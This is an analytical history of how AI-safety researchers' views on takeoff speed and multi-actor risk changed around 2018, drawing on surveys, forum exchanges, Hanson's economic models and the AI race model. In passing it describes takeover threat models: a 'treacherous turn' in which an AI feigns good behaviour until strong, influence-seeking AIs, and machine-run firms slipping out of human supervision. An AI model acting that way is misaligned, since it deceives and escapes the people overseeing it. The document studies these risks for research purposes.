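The 2018 essays could redirect research only if people came to believe them. The evidence that researchers did is a few remarks by people in the field and some surveys, most of which were about something else. It suggests that opinion did change, but gives only a rough idea of how much and when.

### What people in the field noticed

In January 2019 Richard Ngo, then new to AI safety research, attended a conference on beneficial AGI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The attendees' reasons for caring about AI safety varied so much that he wrote up six separate arguments for it. In the discussion that followed, he listed some ways he thought the field had changed over the past decade. In his view, researchers paid less attention to an AI that repeatedly improves itself and more to what happens when hardware scales up, and a greater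 percentage of them expected a slow takeoff.

Ngo gave no figures. He warned that he was a newcomer with a very limited perspective and said he would be happy to be corrected. Because he was looking back over a decade, his remark doesn't show that the change came after February 2018. Wei Dai, who had taken part in these debates since the early days, agreed that the changes were real and were more than a shift in emphasis.

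Ngo suggested three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- New people had joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own.
- Some of the original proponents had changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the proponents, or the proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs, so that only the emphasis had changed.

He had no strong view on their relative importance, but would have been surprised if any one of them accounted for most of the change.

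The simplest version of the takeoff explanation assumes that researchers changed their minds, but newcomers with different views can produce the same overall trend. Suppose a field has 50 researchers, 35 of whom expect a fast takeoff, and 100 newcomers arrive, 30 of whom expect one. The share expecting a fast takeoff falls from 70% to 43%, although nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers' views on takeoff might still influence what they study, but so might their training, their employers and the AI systems they know best.

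Another participant in the discussion thought the change was mostly one of emphasis, with a little of the other two. They thought successes in narrow AI had made it easier to believe that people could build all the parts of a superintelligence directly, so there was less need to assume an AI that does most of the hard work itself. If so, progress in AI moved opinion on takeoff, as in the common-cause account.

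About five years after *Superintelligence* came out, a commenter in a separate online exchange said more people seemed to accept continuous takeoff. Many researchers the commenter had talked to were suspicious of the idea that a single project could leap ahead of the rest of the world, though some still thought a fast takeoff likely. This is hearsay, but it concerns the belief that matters most for the takeoff explanation.

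The exchange was about a selection effect in which people who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop reading, so those who know the arguments well are mostly people who found them convincing. One participant complained that prominent advocates relied too much on a single line of argument, such as an intelligence explosion. If newcomers in the early years mostly heard that argument, those who doubted it would often have left. Once there was also a case for worrying about gradual progress, people with the same doubts had a reason to stay. Opinion in the field would then have shifted partly because more of them stayed.

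A few people reported first-hand that their views had changed. Around the end of 2019, users of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion, nominated the best posts of 2018. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, said that Grace's essay had "Updated me quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". Another user seconded him. Shah was describing how he formed a view, and he didn't say he had previously expected a fast takeoff.

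Ben Garfinkel comes closer to a documented change of mind. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said he had found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first met them but now had a number of qualms. One was that the scenarios often involve massive jumps in the abilities of a single system. He was also uneasy about the newer arguments, many of which came down to a couple of blog posts from the past year. He wouldn't have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending if the whole case for treating AI as an existential risk had rested on those posts.

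### A shift in the arguments or in the membership

Tom Adamczewski wrote "A shift in arguments for AI risk" in February 2019, while working on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute. He described the main argument of *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on alignment, an assumption of discontinuity and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

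In his reading, the assumption of discontinuity supports three parts of the case. A discontinuity would allow one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and prevent people from solving alignment by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If progress is gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

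More recent arguments dropped some of these features. Adamczewski grouped Christiano and Grace together because they gave up discontinuity but kept misalignment as the source of danger. On their account, businesses and governments might deploy misaligned AI throughout the economy, and human values would gradually lose their influence. Other authors worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what humans value. These risks are unrelated to alignment and don't crucially depend on a discontinuity, and Adamczewski thought they were rarely existential in scale.

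This distinction matters because someone can stop expecting a discontinuity and still work on alignment. Shah, one of the few people on record as moving towards continuous takeoff because of the 2018 essays, seems to have done so. Responding to Adamczewski's paper, he called alignment failures without a discontinuity a particularly important kind of risk. He thought misuse, war and competition deserved more investigation, but had no idea how likely they were and said his own work didn't really address them. This is only one case, but for the takeoff explanation to hold, many others must have moved away from alignment after changing their views on takeoff.

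Adamczewski also said it wasn't always clear which arguments motivated people in the field. His paper is therefore good evidence that the published arguments had changed, but weaker evidence that researchers' beliefs had.

A commenter proposed that the community's boundary had moved while the views of the people on either side stayed much the same. The commenter wrote that there were surely people in 2010 who thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that by 2019 more of them were "inside the fence". On this account, the newcomers already had their own concerns when the field came to include them, whereas in Ngo's first explanation they join because of the old arguments and then reject them. Structural work would then seem to grow partly because people had started to count it as AI safety.

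The same commenter doubted that the old and new concerns divided neatly by takeoff view. Early writers worried about whether an AI would keep its values as it modified itself, a concern unrelated to sudden growth. Arms races were a newer concern, but the commenter thought they depend on people expecting a sudden gain in capability to reward whoever moves first. This is slightly overstated, since states also race for gradual advantages, though it fits the earlier point that a belief in fast takeoff can be a reason to study races.

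Another reader thought Adamczewski had left out a common attitude. This reader suspected that many people whose work was motivated by discontinuity considered it less than 50% likely, perhaps even very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. The reader didn't know how many people thought this way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended much the same attitude in 2014. If it was common, fewer people had thought discontinuity likely in the first place, so there were fewer minds to change.

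These accounts may all have been right, but they are also less independent than they look, because they partly reflect conversations among the same people. Adamczewski thanked both Ngo and Shah for help with his drafts and said many of the ideas were originally Garfinkel's. Ngo had thanked Shah too.

### MacAskill's claim and Martin's reply

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, made a stronger claim on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He pointed out that Christiano now described doom as many slightly misaligned systems gradually gaining power, rather than a sudden explosion in a single AI system. MacAskill said that he had no idea how common the different arguments were among researchers, but that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments".

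Sammy Martin replied in 2020 that basic assumptions had changed much less than this suggested. He thought researchers had only become less confident that takeoff would be discontinuous. He considered that shift justified, though many people still expected a discontinuity.

Martin based his case on what the two camps still agreed about. Christiano, who also expected explosive growth eventually, had told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would probably have exploded by the time AI reached human level. They disagreed about the period before then.

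Martin illustrated this with a diagram from *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's version, AI improves at a fairly constant rate until it reaches human level, then speeds up abruptly, and speeds up again once AI does most of the work of improving itself. Martin added a curve that accelerates steadily before human level and is about as steep as Bostrom's afterwards. He argued that predicting a discontinuity requires the further claim that self-improvement suddenly goes from impossible to possible, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile.

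MacAskill and Martin could both be right, since one was describing which arguments people promoted and the other what they believed. Martin's version is better supported, and it is a sufficient starting point for the takeoff explanation. Martin thought a discontinuity would more or less guarantee a singleton, while under continuous progress a singleton would need some specific cause, such as a very large research programme. Losing confidence in discontinuity should therefore have made a world of several powerful actors seem more likely.

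But Martin's main practical lesson was about alignment methods. If progress is continuous, people can use weaker AI systems to supervise slightly stronger ones and repeat the process as abilities grow. After a large jump, the older systems would be too weak to supervise the new ones, so researchers would have to get an AI's values right in one attempt. Another commenter agreed that discontinuities determine which research agendas will work. A shift in takeoff views could thus have changed a lot of research without moving the focus away from single systems.

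### Surveys of safety researchers

The most useful survey of safety researchers is by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, who published it in 2021. They sent it in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, mostly at leading organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios, with a sixth option for anything else.

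| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally gives several AIs a drive for influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
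| War | AI helps bring about or worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe |
| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately misuse AI, outside a war of that kind |

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. So in 2020 the classic picture of one AI taking over quickly was already only one scenario among several. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios involving misaligned AI, so interest in other kinds of risk hadn't displaced concern about alignment.

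Estimates varied widely around these medians. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the best numerical evidence of a shift, and it suggests that many individuals changed their minds, though newcomers may also have contributed.

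This result doesn't directly measure views on takeoff. The classic scenario combines a single system, hostile goals and rapid progress, and a respondent could have come to doubt any of these. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also warned that people might have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first. For example, suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe through the classic scenario at 6% and the total chance of AI catastrophe at 8%, so that the classic scenario accounts for three-quarters of the risk. If the researcher then learns of other dangers and raises the total to 20%, the classic scenario's share falls to 30%, even though its probability is still 6%. This could easily have happened, because the surveyors reported that almost all the other scenarios had gained attention only in the previous four years or so.

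The 69% figure also relies on respondents remembering what they used to think, and they were comparing 2020 with different years. Someone who joined in 2012 might have changed their mind in 2015, well before the essays. The result makes a widespread loss of confidence in the classic scenario quite likely, but doesn't show when or why it happened.

Other surveys of the field help even less. A survey sent in May 2021 to researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several other organisations covered the overall level of existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed leading figures in the field about extinction, the arrival of AGI and the allocation of resources, but not about takeoff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a lack of data on which safety arguments and scenarios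 AI experts find most plausible. The 2020 survey partly fills that gap for safety researchers, but only for a single date.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Surveys of machine-learning researchers provide a longer record, but of a different population. Most of these researchers don't work on AI safety, and there is no reason to think they ever shared that field's early assumptions. AI Impacts surveyed authors from two major conferences for its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and repeated most of the questions for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a third round from autumn 2023, which covered six publication venues.

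The median answers hardly changed on several questions about what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold, within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
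| Chance that machines are vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each year. The last row covers the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The share of respondents who thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct rose from 29% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. The extreme answers became less common, with "quite likely" falling from 12% to 7% and "quite unlikely" from 25% to 20%. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its range, the average probability rose only from about 43% to 45%.

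These results show no general move away from fast takeoff, which is evidence against the idea that safety researchers merely followed a broad change of opinion among machine learning researchers about intelligence explosions. They provide almost no evidence about continuity, because the questions were about what happens after human-level AI, which Christiano also expected to be explosive. A researcher who switched from expecting a sudden jump to expecting gradual progress up to human level could have given the same answers each time.

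They do suggest that most machine-learning researchers never expected a very rapid takeoff. In 2016, the median respondent already put the chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years at 10%. AI Impacts also asked respondents that year to name the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI. Of the 74 who described one, five mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events, and two thought people underestimated systemic social risks. If researchers with this background later moved into AI safety, many would have arrived doubting fast takeoff, as we would expect from both Ngo's first explanation and the moving boundary.

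Response rates were low, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and the respondents were mostly different people each time. Only a repeat survey of the same people could distinguish a change in opinion from a change in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports one from late 2019, which contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey again. Of these, 84 replied, and the researchers could match and use the answers of 49.

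The survey by Zhang and colleagues allows a comparison of opinion before and after 2018, but it has no question about takeoff. They reported forecasts of when human-level AI and various milestones would arrive, and of whether the long-run effects would be good or bad. In the matched group, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that this change wasn't statistically significant, and a later arrival date is compatible with any kind of takeoff.

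In 2022 AI Impacts ran another survey, inviting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and repeating the questions each person had received before. Some people should therefore have answered the intelligence-explosion questions in both 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts' published summary gives no separate results for them. Such results would also describe machine-learning researchers in general, whereas the takeoff explanation is about the much smaller group who had chosen to work on AI safety.

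## Writing on AI risk from many actors before 2018

When Christiano and Grace released their essays in February 2018, people had been writing about competition among advanced AIs, or among the people who build them, for more than twenty years. The essays can't have influenced that earlier work. Much of it came from a handful of authors who answered one another, and several of them took a fast takeoff very seriously.

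### Hanson's economies of copied minds

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if engineers learned to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone could program a human-level AI from scratch. He called such a model an upload. It could do a person's job and make copies of itself that already had its training.

Hanson considered an upload who is a contract lawyer. She doesn't mind whether copies of her exist, but will agree to one if its wages would make its life worth living. The copy can even start in debt, with a loan for its own computer brain and body. If a few uploads reason like this and nobody stops them, they will keep copying until contract lawyers earn little more than the lowest wage any of those uploads would accept. Many of the previous lawyers then lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of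 the profession. Hanson argued that such fast copying would also bring back Darwinian selection on human values, so that most uploads would end up valuing life even when it was hard or short.

No single upload or firm causes this outcome, so it fits the later definition of a structural process. Hanson didn't treat it as a catastrophe. He expected total wealth to rise, and thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay them. He also expected "a sharp transition", starting the day investors could make money from uploads. His scenario therefore combines an abrupt transition with many actors, which makes it an early example of separating the question of how fast change happens from the question of how many actors are involved.

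Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 1998, put a similar competition into a standard growth model. Output depends on technology, labour, computers and other capital. While machines that can replace workers are still too expensive to build, output grows at a yearly rate of

(a + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ).

Here a is the rate at which general technology improves, h is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights of labour, other capital and computers in production are α, β and γ. Once machines can replace workers, the labour supply no longer depends on human births. The αh term disappears, labour's weight moves to computers, and growth becomes

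(a + (α + γ)p) ÷ (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson used 1% for a, 1.5% for h, and weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He assumed computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35%. Growth is then 4.3% a year before the change and 45% after it, so the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a human needs to survive, though people who own a share of the capital could still grow rich.

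In Hanson's model, computers get cheaper over time, with no particular date when somebody invents machine intelligence. In the simplest version, they become able to take over every human job at the same moment, so Hanson also built a version in which people keep a larger advantage in some jobs than in others, and automation spreads job by job. Both versions assume competitive markets from the start, so neither can show whether one project would pull ahead.

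Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would take off in 2008, on the blog they then shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky argued for a fast local takeoff.

Hanson doubted a local takeoff and wrote about economies full of interacting minds, which fits the takeoff explanation. But he began this work 24 years before the shift to continuous takeoff views.

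### Why early advocates wanted a single winner

Bostrom (2004) took a darker view of this kind of competition. In *The future of human evolution*, he argued that unguided evolution might continue to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He thought that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits helped future minds multiply.

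A singleton could carry out such a policy. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, listed several problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve. These included evolution towards dystopia, arms races, and a rush to colonise space that would burn up its resources, as Hanson had predicted in another model. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone had an interest in enforcing. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody would be in a position to correct a bad singleton, whereas if one state among many ruins itself, others can overtake it and its people can leave. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and one of the routes he described was an AI breakthrough that gave one agency a decisive lead.

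Yudkowsky (2008) was much blunter in *Singletons Rule OK*, published on 30 November during his debate with Hanson. He wrote that to him "the non-singleton future is the one that is obviously abhorrent". He argued that if many agents can attack one another, each has to spend huge resources on defence. Without a central system of property rights, they also race to seize whatever is unclaimed, until most of them are frontier replicators who do little else. Nobody in such a future, he wrote, can stop a sadist from running a private solar system full of captive minds.

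Yudkowsky also explained what he would do if he were wrong about takeoff and minds couldn't improve themselves quickly enough to take over. He would try to have uploads set up a central authority, perhaps controlled by majority vote. So his preference for a singleton didn't depend on his forecast of a fast takeoff.

Hanson replied that a project planning for its AI to take over the world had in effect declared war on everyone else. He argued that if new AIs can't take over easily, announcing such a plan could provoke serious, needless conflict. Yudkowsky answered that his own project had attacked nobody, and that an AI with the power to become a singleton needn't use that power to harm or even govern people. Hanson's objection is about structural risk, since the danger he saw comes from how rival groups would react to the plan.

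More than ten years later, in a January 2019 exchange with Richard Ngo, Wei Dai gave a similar account of the early days. He recalled that the focus on creating a singleton arose partly because people thought a local intelligence explosion highly likely, and partly because people including himself thought competition among many powers might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes.

Dai was a participant and had a reason to stress continuity. Ngo had suggested that a field keeping its conclusions but changing its reasons is a warning sign of motivated thinking, and Dai was arguing that this charge was unfair to the founders. He also didn't say how many people had shared the fear. But the documents from 2004 to 2008 support him on Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two people who mattered most, and were written before anyone needed to defend the field's consistency.

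His recollection complicates the takeoff explanation but does not refute it, because he accepted that belief in a local explosion was one of the reasons. If the founders feared competition and thought that one well-designed AI could end it, then they studied single systems partly because of a structural concern. On this reading, a loss of faith in fast local takeoff would have made that remedy look less attainable without removing the concern. People might then have started looking for other remedies. This is a weaker and more plausible version of the claim that the shift redirected research.

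*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) suggested that even if some developers built AIs with the goal of protecting humanity, AIs without that goal might outcompete them and recycle human settlements into raw materials. Sotala compared the AIs without that goal to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of RNA that lost most of their length in a laboratory because shorter strands copied faster. If he was right, aligning one system wouldn't be enough to protect humanity.

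### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models another kind of competition, in which several teams compete to build the first AI and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. It was first published as a Future of Humanity Institute technical report, then in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small,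 capability matters little, so a team can overcome a large disadvantage by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real state of AI research. Because the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

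Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. Against this, its AI is now more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost, and this gives

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or total safety if that figure is 1 or more.

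If two teams compete with μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = ½, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each team has a 25% chance of ending up with a working AI of its own. If both took full precautions, there would be no disaster and each team's chance would be 50%. But that arrangement isn't stable, because a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 while the other stays at 1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5%, and its chance of winning with a working AI from 50% to about 54%.

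Once both teams have cut their precautions equally, neither benefits from the cuts. The more capable team wins, as it would have if both had been completely safe.

The other two cases differ in what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. It chooses that margin divided by e, which is the most safety it can afford. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake it. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

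| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing enmity between them always lowers it. The researchers therefore suggested building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. This work counts as structural because the danger arises even though every team wants to avoid a disaster and behaves rationally.

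But in the model, only the first team to build AI wins. The race then ends, and the precautions taken by the losing teams have no effect. Armstrong and colleagues justified this by assuming that "the first AI will be very powerful and transformative", which is close to the premise of a fast local takeoff. Their paper shows how that premise can lead to research on several actors.

If takeoff were gradual, a team that finished second would lose less, because it would soon have a similar system. Lowering e represents this only roughly, since the model still assumes that a single AI determines the whole outcome. In the two-team example with no information, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. This suggests that a researcher who stopped believing in fast takeoff would have had less reason to worry about this particular race, so for work of this type, the takeoff explanation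 predicts the wrong direction of change.

### Many actors in the writing of 2014 to 2017

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in summer 2014, has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, much of it on subjects Hanson had also written about. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s because machines could do their work more cheaply. AI could similarly push human wages below subsistence and leave people to live on capital or welfare. Digital minds might multiply until they earned only enough to keep running. Competition might also favour minds with no consciousness, producing an enormously rich economy with nobody to enjoy the wealth. A singleton could still form later, through a second technological leap or a treaty. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive,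 but he still worked out multipolar outcomes in detail.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" appeared on 30 July 2014. He uses "Moloch", a name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would make $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops it costs $300 a month. If every farm filters, each makes $700. An owner who switches off his filter makes $999, while the others make $699. Once every owner has done the same, they all make nothing.

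Alexander thought that technology would make such traps worse, and that only something outside the competition could end them. He proposed a superintelligent AI with human values. He expected disaster if several superintelligences arose at once, but hoped that self-improvement would be so fast that one could permanently suppress all competition. Much like Yudkowsky in 2008, he relied on fast takeoff to solve a structural problem.

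Three and a half weeks later, Christiano (2014) predicted in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* that growth would speed up at least tenfold, that human wages would fall, probably very far, and that human values would stop being the only goals shaping the future. He thought these changes would probably happen gradually rather than in discrete jumps. He credited the first two ideas to Hanson's writing on emulations and many of the detailed points to Carl Shulman.

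Christiano illustrated his third impact with PepsiCo. Today the company is a group of humans with a legal duty to serve other humans, so nobody expects it to control 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission no human cares about. As machines take over management, investment and design, companies might pursue goals that are useful to society but worthless in themselves, such as profit. He thought human supervision would become less realistic as the economy grew, and asked readers to imagine a minority of seven billion people managing the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers. He didn't expect much resistance, because most people don't much care whether the agents who hold resources share their long-term values. Machines might also argue persuasively that they deserved equal moral standing.

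He described this part as speculative and thought that regulation or coordination among researchers could prevent it more easily than the other two impacts. Still, it describes humanity losing influence to many AI systems without a sudden takeover. He wrote it three and a half years before "Takeoff speeds" and about two months before his dissent in the reading-group notes on *Superintelligence*.

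Alexander returned to the subject after reading *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of brain emulations. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he wrote that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone. In a follow-up, "Ascended economy?", he expanded on an idea from the review by imagining a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The firm replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, each time for sound commercial reasons. If its customers and owners are eventually automated too, companies could go on trading with one another after the economy has lost all connection with what humans want. This could happen without a leading project or a decisive moment.

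The last of these texts, Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), hardly concerns AI. It explains how institutions can stay stuck in arrangements that many of their members can see are bad. Sometimes the people who make the decisions don't benefit from good ones, sometimes those with knowledge can't convince those with power, and sometimes a system has failed in so many places that no one person can repair it. His main example was an intravenous formula with the wrong mix of fats, which American hospitals kept giving to some newborns long after there was evidence that it was harming them. Yudkowsky was the best-known believer in fast local takeoff, and he kept that belief while writing about structural failure.

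In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) named the race model, "Ascended economy?" and *Inadequate Equilibria* among the forerunners of his work.

Takeoff views seem to have mattered among these authors, though perhaps more for what they wanted to do about competition than for whether they thought about it. Hanson and Christiano expected gradual change and described economies in which many AIs coexist. Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared the same kind of competition but saw a singleton as a possible way to end it, as Alexander did in 2014. This pattern comes from only five people, and they are not independent cases, since Hanson's work figures in nearly all of this writing. Hanson was also an economist, which might explain both his interest in markets and his doubts that a lone project would outgrow the world.

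### What technical researchers studied in May 2018

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) is a useful baseline for which published ideas people in the technical field were working on. It is dated 22 May, three months after the takeoff essays, which is too soon for it to cover much research that the essays might have prompted.

Everitt and colleagues compared nine research programmes, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities, and grouped the main problems into seven clusters. Six were about building a safe system: giving an AI the right goals, keeping it pursuing them, making it accept correction, protecting it from attackers, letting it learn without fatal mistakes and understanding its decisions. The seventh was the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI. Only the Future of Life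 Institute's agenda was broad enough to include it, though Everitt and colleagues added that many of the other organisations evidently cared about the issue.

The review lists "multi-agent systems" further down, among five less obvious problems that had received less attention. The two-sentence entry concerns copies of one AI acting in parallel. Another entry concerns helpers that an AI might create, which could keep running after people shut down the original. Neither entry covers AIs with different owners or competing goals. The review does cite isolated theoretical work on how agents interact, including an observation that an AI might change its own goals to always honour contracts, so that it could make deals more easily.

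Everitt and colleagues gave somewhat more space to competition between developers. Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen had both worried that strong incentives would lead people to turn safe, specialised AI tools into more general agents, and Everitt and colleagues thought this especially likely if several organisations were competing. They gave the race model one sentence, on its finding about information. In about three pages on public policy, they also described growing talk of an AI arms race between states and reported the researcher Seth Baum's advice to avoid presenting AGI as a race that somebody can win. They cited other chapters of *Superintelligence* by number, but not the one on multipolar outcomes.

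This seems to strongly support the claim that the field neglected interacting actors, but it gives less support to the claim that belief in fast takeoff was the reason. Everitt and colleagues found "little consensus" on what would follow the creation of AGI, and treated the idea that it would quickly overtake human intelligence only as a distinct possibility. They didn't discuss Hanson or the new takeoff essays. The single-system agenda they described was evidently compatible with considerable uncertainty about takeoff.

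The methods of the time may also explain why researchers focused on single systems. Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, the most promising framework for building AGI. Its standard setup has one agent and one environment. OpenAI's and DeepMind's lists of safety problems included safe exploration and coping with situations unlike those in training, and an engineer can study either with one agent in a simulated world. Someone who came to these problems from machine learning would have worked on one system at a time, regardless of their views on takeoff.

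Both explanations could be right for different periods. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) quotes an early "default scenario" of Yudkowsky's in which the first self-modifying AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Burden describes the work of that time as mostly about the difficulty of specifying goals and predicting what a superintelligence would do. Expectations of a local takeoff may therefore have helped set the original agenda, and ordinary machine-learning practice may have kept it in place after fewer people shared those expectations.

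The baseline shows only which problems organisations listed and which papers three researchers thought worth citing, not how many people worked on each problem. One of the three, Marcus Hutter, is best known for a mathematical theory of a single ideally intelligent agent, and the review draws on that theory throughout. Researchers in arms control, international relations or the economics of automation would hardly appear in a survey of AGI safety, even if they were studying the kinds of competition that Hanson and Christiano had described. For more on policy, Everitt and colleagues referred readers to other sources, including material on the global politics of AI that Allan Dafoe had put together in 2017.

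## The first structural-risk and gradual-failure texts, 2018–2019

On 27 August 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance, the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. The takeoff essays had come out six months earlier and may have changed parts of the agenda, but they can't have given him the idea. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, dated his first draft to July 2017, seven months before the essays, and in a talk that year he was already calling for urgent research on how AI might destabilise international politics. In an interview before publication, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described the document as "in the works".

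### A governance agenda that took no side on takeoff

Dafoe began with a hypothetical lab that realises it could, with a big push, reach superhuman ability in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. One lab on the verge of a breakthrough is closer to the old picture of AI risk than to Christiano's steadily accelerating economy. Dafoe then described four sources of catastrophic risk:

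- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- AI could lead to war between great powers, for instance by rewarding whoever strikes first.
- Superhuman AI might not share human values. Dafoe thought this much more likely if labs and countries are racing, because safety work takes time and money.
- Competition could gradually erode what people value, as each actor keeps giving up things it cares about in order to hold on to wealth and power.

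He treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible for them, so he looked to institutions for a remedy.

He put takeoff first among his research questions because the answer affects what else is worth studying. If AI improves suddenly across a broad range of tasks, he reasoned, there is little point in working out which abilities will arrive first, since most will arrive together. One possible cause of such a jump is "overhang". Suppose progress is limited by whichever is scarcest of algorithms, data and computing power. If the world already has plenty of data and computing power, one better algorithm can produce a jump.

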